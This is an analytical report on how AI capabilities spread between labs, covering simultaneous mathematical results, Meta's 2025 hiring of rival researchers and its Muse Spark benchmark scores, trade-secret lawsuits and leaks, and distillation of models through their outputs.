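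OpenAI clearly didn't choose the problem independently, whichever account of the method is right. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had no finished Navier–Stokes proof that the rumor could have passed on, so OpenAI's model had to do a great deal of the work. The pair's Euler result suggests that public models weren't hopelessly far behind, at least with experts guiding them for a year.

### Two announcements on one Monday

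The exponential time hypothesis is the one major open problem that OpenAI and Anthropic announced solving on the same day. It concerns the problem of setting n switches to satisfy a list of rules. Each rule specifies positions for three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its specified position. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that the number of steps needed in the worst case always grows exponentially with n. This allowed for faster methods, such as one taking 1.4ⁿ steps, but ruled out a method taking only 2^√n steps.

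OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on October 26 that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Models Simultaneously Refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Samoilova, 2026) describes the discoveries as independent and says both came with computer-checked proofs. OpenAI's proof also estimates how many solutions a puzzle has, and this difference is some evidence that neither lab copied the other.

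The shared date is less of a coincidence than it seems. The references in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) date OpenAI's preprint to October 17, nine days before the announcement. OpenAI had asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead a group that would check and explain the result, and Williams recruited the two researchers who proposed the hypothesis. Xu (2026) reports in *OpenAI Uses AI to Refute a Foundational Hypothesis of Computer Science* that the company didn't ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic had been more careful with its 3SUM proof, which it showed to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September under a confidentiality agreement.

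Word of OpenAI's result could therefore have reached Anthropic before the announcement. Anthropic might then have hurried to find a proof or to publish one it already had. In either case, its model could solve the problem too, and there is no public sign that OpenAI's proof itself leaked. The two labs' private models were probably close in mathematical ability by late October, even if Anthropic had heard about OpenAI's result.

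### Labs that stayed quiet

A lab can have an ability without announcing it, as DeepMind did with Gopher. In spring 2026, thezvi considered mathematics a relative weakness of Anthropic and observed in *AI #162* that the company had so far chosen not to show off unreleased models on the subject. By September, Anthropic had the 3SUM proof.

None of the 2026 results described here came from Google or a Chinese lab. This is weak evidence that Google was behind, since it had matched OpenAI at the Olympiad and could have been withholding results, as Anthropic had. There is less evidence that the Chinese labs had kept up. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that DeepSeek could match a contest score within months, but Shao and colleagues found that the hardest Olympiad-level problems remained difficult for the model. Those problems are much easier than the ones OpenAI and Anthropic solved a year later.

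## Meta's 2025 hiring and what staff carry with them

A lab that hasn't worked out a method can hire people who already use it. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic within a few weeks. These hires are about as close as the industry has come to a natural experiment on staff movement, because Meta was clearly behind beforehand and an independent tester has measured its models since.

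Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, had disappointed. That summer Meta still had no reasoning model, months after DeepSeek had published a recipe for one. Lack of money didn't seem to be the cause. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would spend between $64 billion and $72 billion on data centers that year, compared with total capital spending of $28 billion in 2023.

### Who moved

On June 30, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in a memo to staff. It named 11 technical recruits. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic, and the last was a former Google engineer who had since worked at a startup. The most relevant to reasoning models and large training runs were these:

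| Recruit | Came from | Earlier work, according to the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought; the o-series |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4, o3; led work on synthetic data |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | o1-mini, o3, o4-mini; led a post-training group |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Pretraining for Gemini, reasoning for Gemini 2.5; earlier, Gopher and Chinchilla |
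| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Post-training, coding and reasoning for Gemini |

Zhao had also been a key researcher on o1 and became the new lab's chief scientist in July. *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025) reports that more than a dozen OpenAI employees had joined Meta in the previous two months. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* adds two more OpenAI reasoning researchers, Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung. Together, these people had seen most of what OpenAI knew about training reasoning models and much of what Google knew.

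Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) cites a Meta deal worth $250 million over four years for researcher Matt Deitke. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports a $200 million package for an engineer who had led Apple's AI models team, and notes that the median chief executive of a big American company made $17.1 million in 2024. Meta reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years, a figure Meta disputes. Tulloch refused at first but joined a few months later.

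The headline numbers probably exceed what Meta was certain to pay. Much of the compensation was in stock, and *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* explains that such grants usually depend on performance and can take more than four years to pay out in full. A recruit who leaves early may forfeit shares, which also makes it expensive to take the same knowledge to a third company.

OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", in a memo quoted by Axios (2025). OpenAI began revising its pay, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", according to Semafor. The Decoder (2025) reported in August that two researchers had returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta.

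### What a person can take

An employee who changes jobs may use general skill and experience, but not the old employer's files or code. American trade-secret law can also protect some of what the employee remembers, such as a specific recipe or even the results of failed research. But it is hard to prove that a researcher who advises against an idea is using a secret and not just good judgment. California, where several of these labs have their headquarters, does not enforce most non-compete agreements, so a researcher there can usually go straight to a rival.

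Knowing what failed could be very valuable, since labs use most of their research computing for experiments. A member of the o1 team could have told a new employer in one sentence not to bother with tree search. Experience also helps a team decide when to keep going. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped late in training, and a team that had never seen this happen might have given up earlier.

Recruits have to leave behind the working system, including the training code, the cleaned data, the automatic graders and most of their colleagues. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), an announcement of a later model, describes "rebuilding our stack from first principles".

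Specific secrets also go out of date. People who left OpenAI in June 2025 had probably seen unreleased work, including parts of GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. By the time Meta had a new model to sell, rivals had released several generations of models. Judgment about how to run experiments would have stayed useful longer.

### What the new lab released

Meta released Muse Spark, the lab's first model, on April 8, 2026, a little over nine months after the memo. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, on which Muse Spark scored 52. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) places it fourth, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three updates followed within five months, which the company tested in *Muse Spark 1.1*, *Muse Spark 1.2* and *Muse Spark 1.3* (all 2026):

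| Model | Test published | Months after the memo | Score | Leader at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 | 9 | 52 | one of three rival models | – |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 10, 2026 | 12 | 51 | Claude Fable 5 (60) | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 5, 2026 | 13 | 54 | Claude Opus 5 (61) | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, public version | September 2, 2026 | 14 | 61 | Claude Fable 5.1 (66) | 5 |

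Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the index, so only the gaps can be compared between rows. On the July version, for instance, the original Muse Spark scored 43. A stronger setting of Muse Spark 1.3, available only to Meta's partners, scored 62 in September, behind only two Anthropic models. Zuckerberg had written in the memo that the new lab should "get to the frontier in the next year or so", and by this measure it roughly did.

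The jump from Llama 4 Maverick's 18 to Muse Spark's 52 exaggerates the importance of the hires, because Llama 4 was not a reasoning model. By April 2026, dozens of developers could train one from published methods, and Meta would surely have had one without the recruits. Muse Spark came out 19 months after o1-preview and nearly 15 months after R1, so the recruits can't have given Meta the basic idea and at most helped it use a public technique well.

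Chinese labs are a better comparison, because they had much less compute and hadn't hired a dozen people from OpenAI. Muse Spark beat Z.ai's GLM-5.1 in April. But in July Muse Spark 1.1 only tied with GLM-5.2, and a week later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored six points higher at 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). In September, Muse Spark 1.3 was only one point ahead of Z.ai's latest model. A company could evidently get within a few points of Meta without Meta's recruits. These scores don't show that the hiring was a waste, because some of the Chinese labs may have had help from copying American models' outputs, and an index can miss differences in quality that users would notice.

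There is also no sign that the hires ended anyone's *private* lead. Muse Spark approached the capabilities of models that rivals were already selling. If former OpenAI staff had brought over the knowledge needed to build an unreleased capability, Meta should have shown that capability at about the same time as OpenAI or soon afterward, and none of its 2026 releases appears to fit that pattern.

### Labs founded by people who left

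Founders who leave a leading lab take their experience with them but have to buy everything else. The times from founding to a frontier-level model vary widely:

| Lab | Founded | Where key founders had worked | First frontier-level public model | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | early 2021 | OpenAI | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | about 3 years |
| xAI | March 2023 | DeepMind, Google, OpenAI | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 months |
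| Mistral | April 2023 | DeepMind, Meta | none that led or tied the leaders | – |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | OpenAI | none | – |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | OpenAI | none by November 2026 | – |

Anthropic's founders included several of the people behind GPT-3 and OpenAI's scaling research, but they still took three years to match GPT-4 in public. They progressed faster than their public releases suggest, since Anthropic reportedly finished training an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022, about 18 months after its founding, and held it back until the following March. Anthropic was also a small startup then, with a fraction of OpenAI's money. It later reached the top of the index, which shows that the founders' knowledge did not hold it back, but it needed a great deal of compute to get there.

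xAI got there sooner by buying chips. It built a cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA processors in 2024 and used it for Grok 3. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and its successor were probably inefficient for their size, which suggests that xAI made up for weaker techniques with more hardware. It took more than twice as long as Meta's new lab took to produce Muse Spark, though Meta already had data centers, engineers and years of experience with Llama.

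Two of Mistral's founders had worked on Llama at Meta, and one came from DeepMind. Mistral matched GPT-3.5 with Mixtral within eight months of its founding, but hasn't kept pace with the leaders since. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis counted six labs with a model scoring above 50: Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI (by then called SpaceXAI), Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai.

Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released a small open-weight model called Inkling 2 Mini in November 2026. It scored 20, while Meta's small model, Muse Ember, scored 36 that month, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). A small model is a poor guide to the best a lab can do, and Thinking Machines designed this one to be cheap to run. Still, 21 months after its founding, Thinking Machines had not released a leading model, and Meta had hired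 away one of its founders.

Outsiders can't tell how advanced Safe Superintelligence is compared with other labs. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said at the start that the company would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so its lack of a product is weak evidence about what it has in-house.

### Where researchers go

The venture capital firm SignalFire tracked job changes in its 2025 *State of Talent Report*, using public career data from before Meta's hiring spree:

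| Lab | Share of staff still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire also found that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. If departing staff carry much with them, Anthropic should have gained the most in this period, and OpenAI's and DeepMind's methods should have been fairly well known there. But the figures cover engineers in general, most of whom would have known only a small part of their lab's work. The figures also can't show whether the hiring led to Anthropic's success or resulted from it.

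More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), and Apple is suing over how OpenAI questioned some job candidates. Axios adds that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle remaining staff.

Pay tends to pull researchers toward labs that already have the most compute. Epoch AI puts junior research salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the OpenAI and Anthropic salaries are still about double. Some people move the other way, for example from OpenAI to Mistral, but Epoch AI doubts that these moves favor the poorer labs much overall.

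### What economists have found

Economists have traced knowledge through job changes in other industries, mostly with employment records, patents and citations. In *Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility* (2012), Stoyanov and Zubanov matched workers to firms across Danish manufacturing and found that firms that hired people from more productive competitors gained an average of 0.35% in productivity the following year. That gain is small, but it came from ordinary hiring, where one new worker joins a whole factory.

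*The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, 2011) followed 9,483 elite life scientists and counted citations to work published before a move, so that better work at the new institution couldn't affect the result. Citations from other scientists at the new location rose markedly, while citations from those at the old location hardly fell. An AI lab that loses a researcher probably also keeps most of the knowledge, and the main damage is that a rival now has it too.

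The most discouraging evidence about Meta's strategy comes from studies of Wall Street analysts. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 top-ranked stock analysts between 1988 and 1996. When these analysts changed firms, their performance fell by about 20% on average and hadn't recovered five years later. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found that the drop was worst for people who moved alone or went to a weaker firm, and that those who went to a firm with better resources showed no significant decline.

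Meta's recruits moved under the more favorable of these conditions, since many had worked together at OpenAI and they joined a company with plenty of chips. An analyst's job is very different from training a model, but the study is still a good reason to expect more from a group that moves together than from a famous researcher who moves alone.

### Separating people from compute

The Meta case is hard to interpret mainly because capital, talent and computing power changed at once. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, described a wager on all three. Each attracts the others. Zuckerberg's memo promised recruits "significantly more compute than smaller labs", which draws researchers who want to run big experiments.

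Meta had far more compute than DeepSeek when it released Llama 4, and the result was still poor, so compute alone wasn't enough. But after the hires, Meta kept increasing its spending, and it also replaced the managers, reorganized the teams and rewrote the software. Any of these changes could have helped.

Sorting other labs by what they had gives a rough cross-check:

| | Plenty of compute | Much less compute |
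|---|---|---|
| Many staff from leading labs | Meta since 2025, xAI: reached or approached the frontier | Mistral, Thinking Machines: no leading model |
| Few recent staff from leading labs | Meta before 2025: Llama 4 disappointed | DeepSeek, Moonshot: within months of the frontier |

The table suggests that a lab needs both compute (top row) and experienced people (left column). DeepSeek and Moonshot are exceptions, since they had less of both and did better than Mistral. Good engineers who learn from published work can apparently make up for a lot of missing inside experience, at least for catching up. With so few labs in each cell, one or two unusual companies could easily produce the whole pattern.

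Microsoft doesn't fit either. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and most of the staff of his startup, Inflection, in a deal reportedly worth about $650 million. The group's first large language model, MAI-1-preview, appeared 17 months later and entered a popular public ranking in 13th place. Microsoft had money and chips, but its contract with OpenAI restricted what it could build, and it could already use OpenAI's models. So it may not have tried as hard as Meta.

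A better test would compare compute efficiency before and after the hires. Meta reportedly claimed that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. The industry's efficiency improves an estimated threefold a year, so a tenfold gain would normally take about two years. If the claim is right, Meta made that gain in one year, and better techniques were a big part of its recovery, not just more chips. Some of the gain would still have come from published work, and Llama 4 was an easy model to improve on.

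Another approach would be to compare skills within one lab. All of Meta's teams shared the same budget, so if the recruits mattered, its models should have improved most in the areas the recruits knew. Muse Spark's results fit this fairly well. Many of the hires had worked on reasoning or on images and sound, and the model came second among the models tested on MMMU-Pro, a test of image understanding, and third on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. It was weaker at long agentic tasks. Anthropic was strong in that area, but the only Anthropic recruit in the memo had worked on running models efficiently.

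But Meta may have hired for the skills it already planned to emphasize, in which case it would also have put more compute into them. The weakness also didn't last. By September the partner-only version of Muse Spark 1.3 had the best score of any model on Tau3-Bench Banking, a test of customer-service agents. In October Meta credited a larger base model, trained at its new gigawatt-scale data center, for Muse Wonder's better performance on tasks Meta hadn't specifically trained it for.

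## Leaks, theft and trade-secret lawsuits

The researchers Meta hired in 2025 were free to take their experience with them, but not their old employers' files. A company that believes someone has taken files can sue or go to the police, and the resulting court records are the best public evidence of what leaves a lab. Only a few such cases have involved frontier AI companies, and no one has shown in any of them that a rival gained a capability from stolen material.

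### What a company has to prove

In the US, companies can bring these suits under a federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act. The trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler explains in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that the company suing has to show three things:

1. It had a trade secret. It must say specifically what the secret was, and "our training methods" would probably be too vague.
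2. It took reasonable steps to protect the secret, such as confidentiality agreements and limits on access.
3. The defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret by improper means.

A lab that sues a rival, and not just its own former employee, has to connect the rival to the third point. Showing that a new hire had the files, or that the rival would have found them useful, isn't enough.

California law makes this harder. Courts in many places accept the "inevitable disclosure" argument, under which someone who moves to a very similar job can't help using the old employer's secrets. They can then act before any secret has been used. California courts reject the argument because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete agreement, which state policy forbids. The old employer therefore has to wait for evidence that a secret has actually been transferred.

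British courts will enforce a non-compete if it is no broader than the employer reasonably needs. According to press reports in 2025, Google DeepMind made some of its London staff wait up to a year, with pay, before joining a competitor. A year is long compared with the leads in this field. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after o1-preview, so someone who left OpenAI in September 2024 and waited a year would have started their next job after the basic method had been published. But the wait does little to protect secrets that DeepMind's London staff share with colleagues in California, who can join a competitor immediately.

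### xAI v. OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and nearly all of them went to OpenAI. xAI sued OpenAI that September. It alleged that one engineer, Xuechen Li, had taken its entire source code and that another, Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code and other internal material. xAI said the information at issue included how it trained and fine-tuned its Grok models, how it built its data centers and what it paid suppliers.

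OpenAI argued in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that xAI hadn't alleged that OpenAI acquired, used or knew about xAI's secrets. It also said Fraiture had deleted the material before he started work. In a separate filing, OpenAI attributed the departures to an "unmanageable work schedule" at xAI and to antisemitic posts by Grok.

Judge Rita Lin sided with OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). The claims about the other departing staff were even weaker. xAI alleged that two had kept old work chats and that one had tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centers after starting at OpenAI. It didn't allege that two others had taken anything. Lin thought xAI might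 have a case against a couple of its former employees, but it had sued only OpenAI in this suit.

xAI had already sued Li separately, and its early success there hurt its case against OpenAI. It won a temporary order that kept Li from working at OpenAI until xAI could confirm that he no longer had its information. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer. As Tishler points out, this probably protected xAI's secrets, but it also meant that xAI couldn't claim Li had used them on the job at OpenAI.

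xAI's next version of the complaint focused on Li's job interview. Li had been a senior engineer responsible for reinforcement learning and post-training on Grok 4, and OpenAI had asked for a presentation about a past project. xAI said that Li's slides covered its training recipes, which methods had given the best results and what had gone wrong. If Li did present all this in detail, the interview would be one of the best-documented cases of training know-how passing between frontier labs.

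Lin never had to decide whether that happened. On June 15, 2026 she dismissed the case without leave to amend, so xAI could not file another version in her court. US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* gives several reasons:

- Employers routinely ask candidates about earlier work, and xAI had no facts suggesting that OpenAI asked for anything secret.
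- xAI didn't file the slides with its complaint. It was unclear how detailed they were, or whether Li had shown them to anyone.
- The first slide was marked "confidential material", but OpenAI's engineers could have taken this to mean Li's promise to keep the recruitment confidential.
- Even if the interviewers had recognized a secret, hearing it would not have been enough. A company "acquires" a secret under the law only by doing something to get it.

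In the separate case, Li had invoked the constitutional right against self-incrimination when asked about sharing xAI's secrets with OpenAI. Lin wrote that even if a court inferred from this that Li had shared them, that wouldn't show that OpenAI knew they were xAI's secrets.

Under the ruling, a lab could interview dozens of a rival's engineers and learn a good deal with little legal risk, even if it hires none of them, so long as it doesn't ask for secrets or use any that it recognizes. But Li's presentation is unlikely to have given OpenAI a capability it lacked, and at most would have saved it some experiments. xAI claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, but nine days before making Li an offer on July 28, 2025, OpenAI had announced that one of its unreleased models had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad.

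Trade-secret disputes are more likely when hundreds of people change employers, because files can move in both directions. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that former Apple staff had brought hardware secrets with them. OpenAI countersued in November, alleging that one person had joined from Apple, stayed briefly and gone back with dozens of OpenAI's documents. *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Shultz, 2026) describes both filings. Neither company has proved its claims. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often files move this way, because companies also sue for tactical reasons. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* called litigation a powerful tool against competitors and former employees, partly because other kinds of intellectual property protect AI poorly.

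### Finding a stolen technique inside a model

If the case had survived, xAI would have needed to show that OpenAI used its secrets. In other industries, outsiders can often see such use. If a salesperson leaves with a customer list and the new employer starts calling those customers, it is easy to infer that the employer is using the list. But a training recipe affects a model's billions of weights in ways that even its developers can't trace. Tishler doubts that an outsider could link a particular stolen file to a particular ability without access to the rival's internal records.

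Judges have sometimes accepted indirect evidence. In a 2019 case, the self-driving car company WeRide accused its former chief executive and a former head of hardware of taking its code to a startup. The startup demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after one of them left. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed these abilities independently in that time, and the judge found the evidence strong enough for a preliminary order against the startup.

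Catching up quickly is much weaker evidence of theft between AI labs, because most of them have done it. DeepSeek released its first reasoning model just under ten weeks after o1-preview, and there is no public sign that it had stolen anything. Outsiders could easily have overlooked the work it had already done.

Matching bugs can also be a clue, because copied code can carry its bugs with it. Autodesk, which makes design software, persuaded a court to let its case go ahead by pointing to bugs in a competitor's product that matched bugs in its own. A copied training idea would seldom leave this kind of evidence, because the rival would write its own code and train on its own data.

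### The Google chip files

Prosecutors have had more success than xAI, though their case was against an individual. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, was found guilty of economic espionage. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023 while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which was Ding's own startup. Ding told potential investors that the startup could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

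The files described Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They didn't include model weights or a training recipe. A company using them would still have had to design its own version, get the chips manufactured and train a model on them, which would probably have taken years. Prosecutors argued that the files would have let Ding skip large parts of the design work.

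The defense replied that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. It also argued that they weren't trade secrets because more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In January 2026, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

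In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The charge requires proof that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would, and he ruled that prosecutors hadn't shown this. He upheld the theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

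Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing the conviction.

The best-proven theft from a frontier AI company involved hardware designs, and nobody has shown that a competitor built anything from them. Google locked Ding out in late 2023, about a year and a half after the thefts began, when it learned that he had pitched the startup to investors at a public event in China. Google might have taken longer to notice if he had kept quiet.

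### Accidental exposures

Labs and their partners also expose confidential material by mistake. The clearest case involving a model's weights came in January 2024, when the weights of a Mistral model appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked them. He described the model as an old one that Mistral had made by training Meta's Llama 2 further.

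This leak did spread a capability, but not a frontier one, because OpenAI had been selling a better model, GPT-4, for ten months. Competitors could also learn little from the weights about how Mistral had trained the model.

In 2026 the press also reported exposures of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and of files belonging to companies that supply labs with training data. Claude Code connects Anthropic's models to a user's files and tools. A competitor could study its source code for ideas about building a better agent, but would still need a model good enough to run in it.

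The data companies' files could be more valuable, depending on what was in them. A rival that obtained a set of tasks with grading instructions would learn what another lab was training its models to do, possibly before the resulting model came out. If the set were large enough, the rival could also train on it directly. There is no public evidence that any lab gained a capability from either exposure.

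### Are the labs badly guarded?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that AI labs protect their secrets poorly. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. He thought stealing techniques mattered more at the time than stealing weights, and predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months.

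Aschenbrenner estimated that those techniques would be worth at least a tenfold increase in computing power to a rival. The figure depends on how far ahead the victim is. He assumed that compute efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude a year, so a lead in techniques is worth a factor of about 10^(0.5 × years). A two-year lead is worth a factor of 10, but a six-month lead only about 1.8. His estimate makes sense if American labs would otherwise stay years ahead, as he expected. It is too high if rivals usually discover the techniques themselves within months, though one important idea could be worth much more than the average suggests.

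In the essay, Aschenbrenner singled out reinforcement learning as one of the next big advances to protect. About seven months later, DeepSeek and Moonshot had both used it to match o1. China got the breakthrough, as he had predicted, and sooner than he had feared. But the two companies seem to have relied on OpenAI's public example and their own research, so tighter security at OpenAI might not have delayed them much.

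Most of his evidence concerned weak defenses, not actual thefts. Google DeepMind, for example, had rated its own protection of model weights at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. The one theft he cited was Ding's, which he called "probably just the tip of the iceberg". He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption that China was downloading American labs' research and code every night, but Andreessen offered no evidence for it there. At Google, 160,000 people had access to many of the files, which supports the claim that security was loose but doesn't show how many of them took something.

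The thin public record can't settle the matter, because a successful theft would rarely appear in it. The company may not notice the theft, and if it does, it may stay silent because a lawsuit would alarm customers and could force it to describe the secret in court. A researcher who remembers a technique leaves no evidence of copied files. A government that steals research has strong reasons to hide it, and the victim's own government may classify what it learns. The cases that reach court are therefore likely to involve careless thieves such as Ding.

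The timing of rivals' progress gives some indirect evidence about unreported thefts. If rivals regularly stole working techniques from one another, they should sometimes demonstrate a new capability before the lab that developed it had revealed anything. Examples of this are hard to find from GPT-3 to the reasoning models, because most rivals caught up only after an announcement or a release. DeepMind came closest with Gopher, but it could learn from OpenAI's published GPT-3 paper. This pattern makes it less likely that rivals have gained whole new capabilities early through theft. It is much weaker evidence against thefts that only saved a competitor some compute or a few failed experiments, because the resulting improvements would look like good engineering.

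## Copying a model through its outputs

Once a model is on sale, a rival can distill it by training its own model on the answers, without stealing any files. This isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. American export controls don't cover distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune.

### How distillation works

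In the original method, which Google researchers described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match a "teacher" model's probabilities. If a sentence begins "The cat sat on the", the teacher might give "mat" a 60% chance of coming next, "sofa" a 20% chance, and thousands of other tokens tiny chances. The student learns more from these numbers than it would from the one token the teacher picks.

Companies that sell access to a model don't normally reveal the full set of probabilities, so a rival has to work with finished text:

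1. Collect prompts in the area where the student needs to improve.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, along with any reasoning it shows.
3. Throw out bad answers, for instance by checking math results against known solutions.
4. Train the student to predict the saved text, one token at a time.

If the student gives the next token in the saved text a probability of p, its penalty for that token is −log p. The penalty is about 2.3 when p is 10% and 0.1 when p is 90%. Pretraining uses the same calculation, so a lab that can train a model already has the software. A rival can also have the teacher write practice problems or grade the student's attempts.

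All of these uses require outputs from the teacher model, so distillation can't begin while a model is used only inside its own lab, unless an insider or early customer passes on saved outputs. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research center at Georgetown University, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that even with full access, a rival can't copy a whole model this way. It can only speed up or skip some of the steps in building its own.

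### The second O1 Replication Journey paper

For the first O1 Replication Journey paper, Qin and colleagues used tree search to build 327 examples of long reasoning. In November 2024 the same group got tens of thousands of examples by prompting o1 itself (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024, *O1 Replication Journey – Part 2*). OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought, but the researchers got o1 to write out long solutions by prompting it carefully. They didn't fully describe their method, citing OpenAI's terms of use.

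The researchers started with a 72-billion-parameter math model from Alibaba and a set of Olympiad-level problems with numerical answers. They first trained the model on ordinary solutions that GPT-4o mini had rewritten to be longer and more detailed, then on samples from o1. They used no reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 85.5% |
| Alibaba model trained on o1 samples | 13 of 30 | 87.2% |
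| o1-mini | 21 of 30 | 90.0% |

The copy beat o1-preview on AIME by one question, which could easily be luck. It was well behind o1-mini, whose outputs it was apparently trained on. The comparison leaves out the Alibaba model's score before the copying, so it isn't clear how much of the result came from copying o1. Still, a mostly academic group had roughly matched o1-preview on contest math ten weeks after that model's release, with a much simpler method than the tree search the group had tried first.

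Math was a favorable case. The researchers also trained a general Alibaba model on about 5,000 of the o1 samples and their Chinese translations. It picked up o1's way of answering without learning more facts. Its ratings for general answer quality rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one test, but its score on SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, stayed at about 10%, and its score on a Chinese fact test fell.

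Huang and colleagues warned that a model trained on another model's outputs is limited by that model, and that labs relying on copying may stop developing new methods.

### What a smaller copy loses

DeepSeek ran a much larger experiment on its own model. It generated about 800,000 samples with R1 and used them to train six smaller open models, again without reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* gives their scores, with GPT-4o's for comparison:

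| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (671 billion weights, 37 billion used per token) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
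| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o (not a copy) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

How much a copy loses depends heavily on the test. The smallest copy of R1 kept 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only about a quarter of its score on programming. On GPQA, it kept little of R1's margin over the 25% that guessing would get. It scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, a math contest, so someone who looked only at that result would greatly overrate it.

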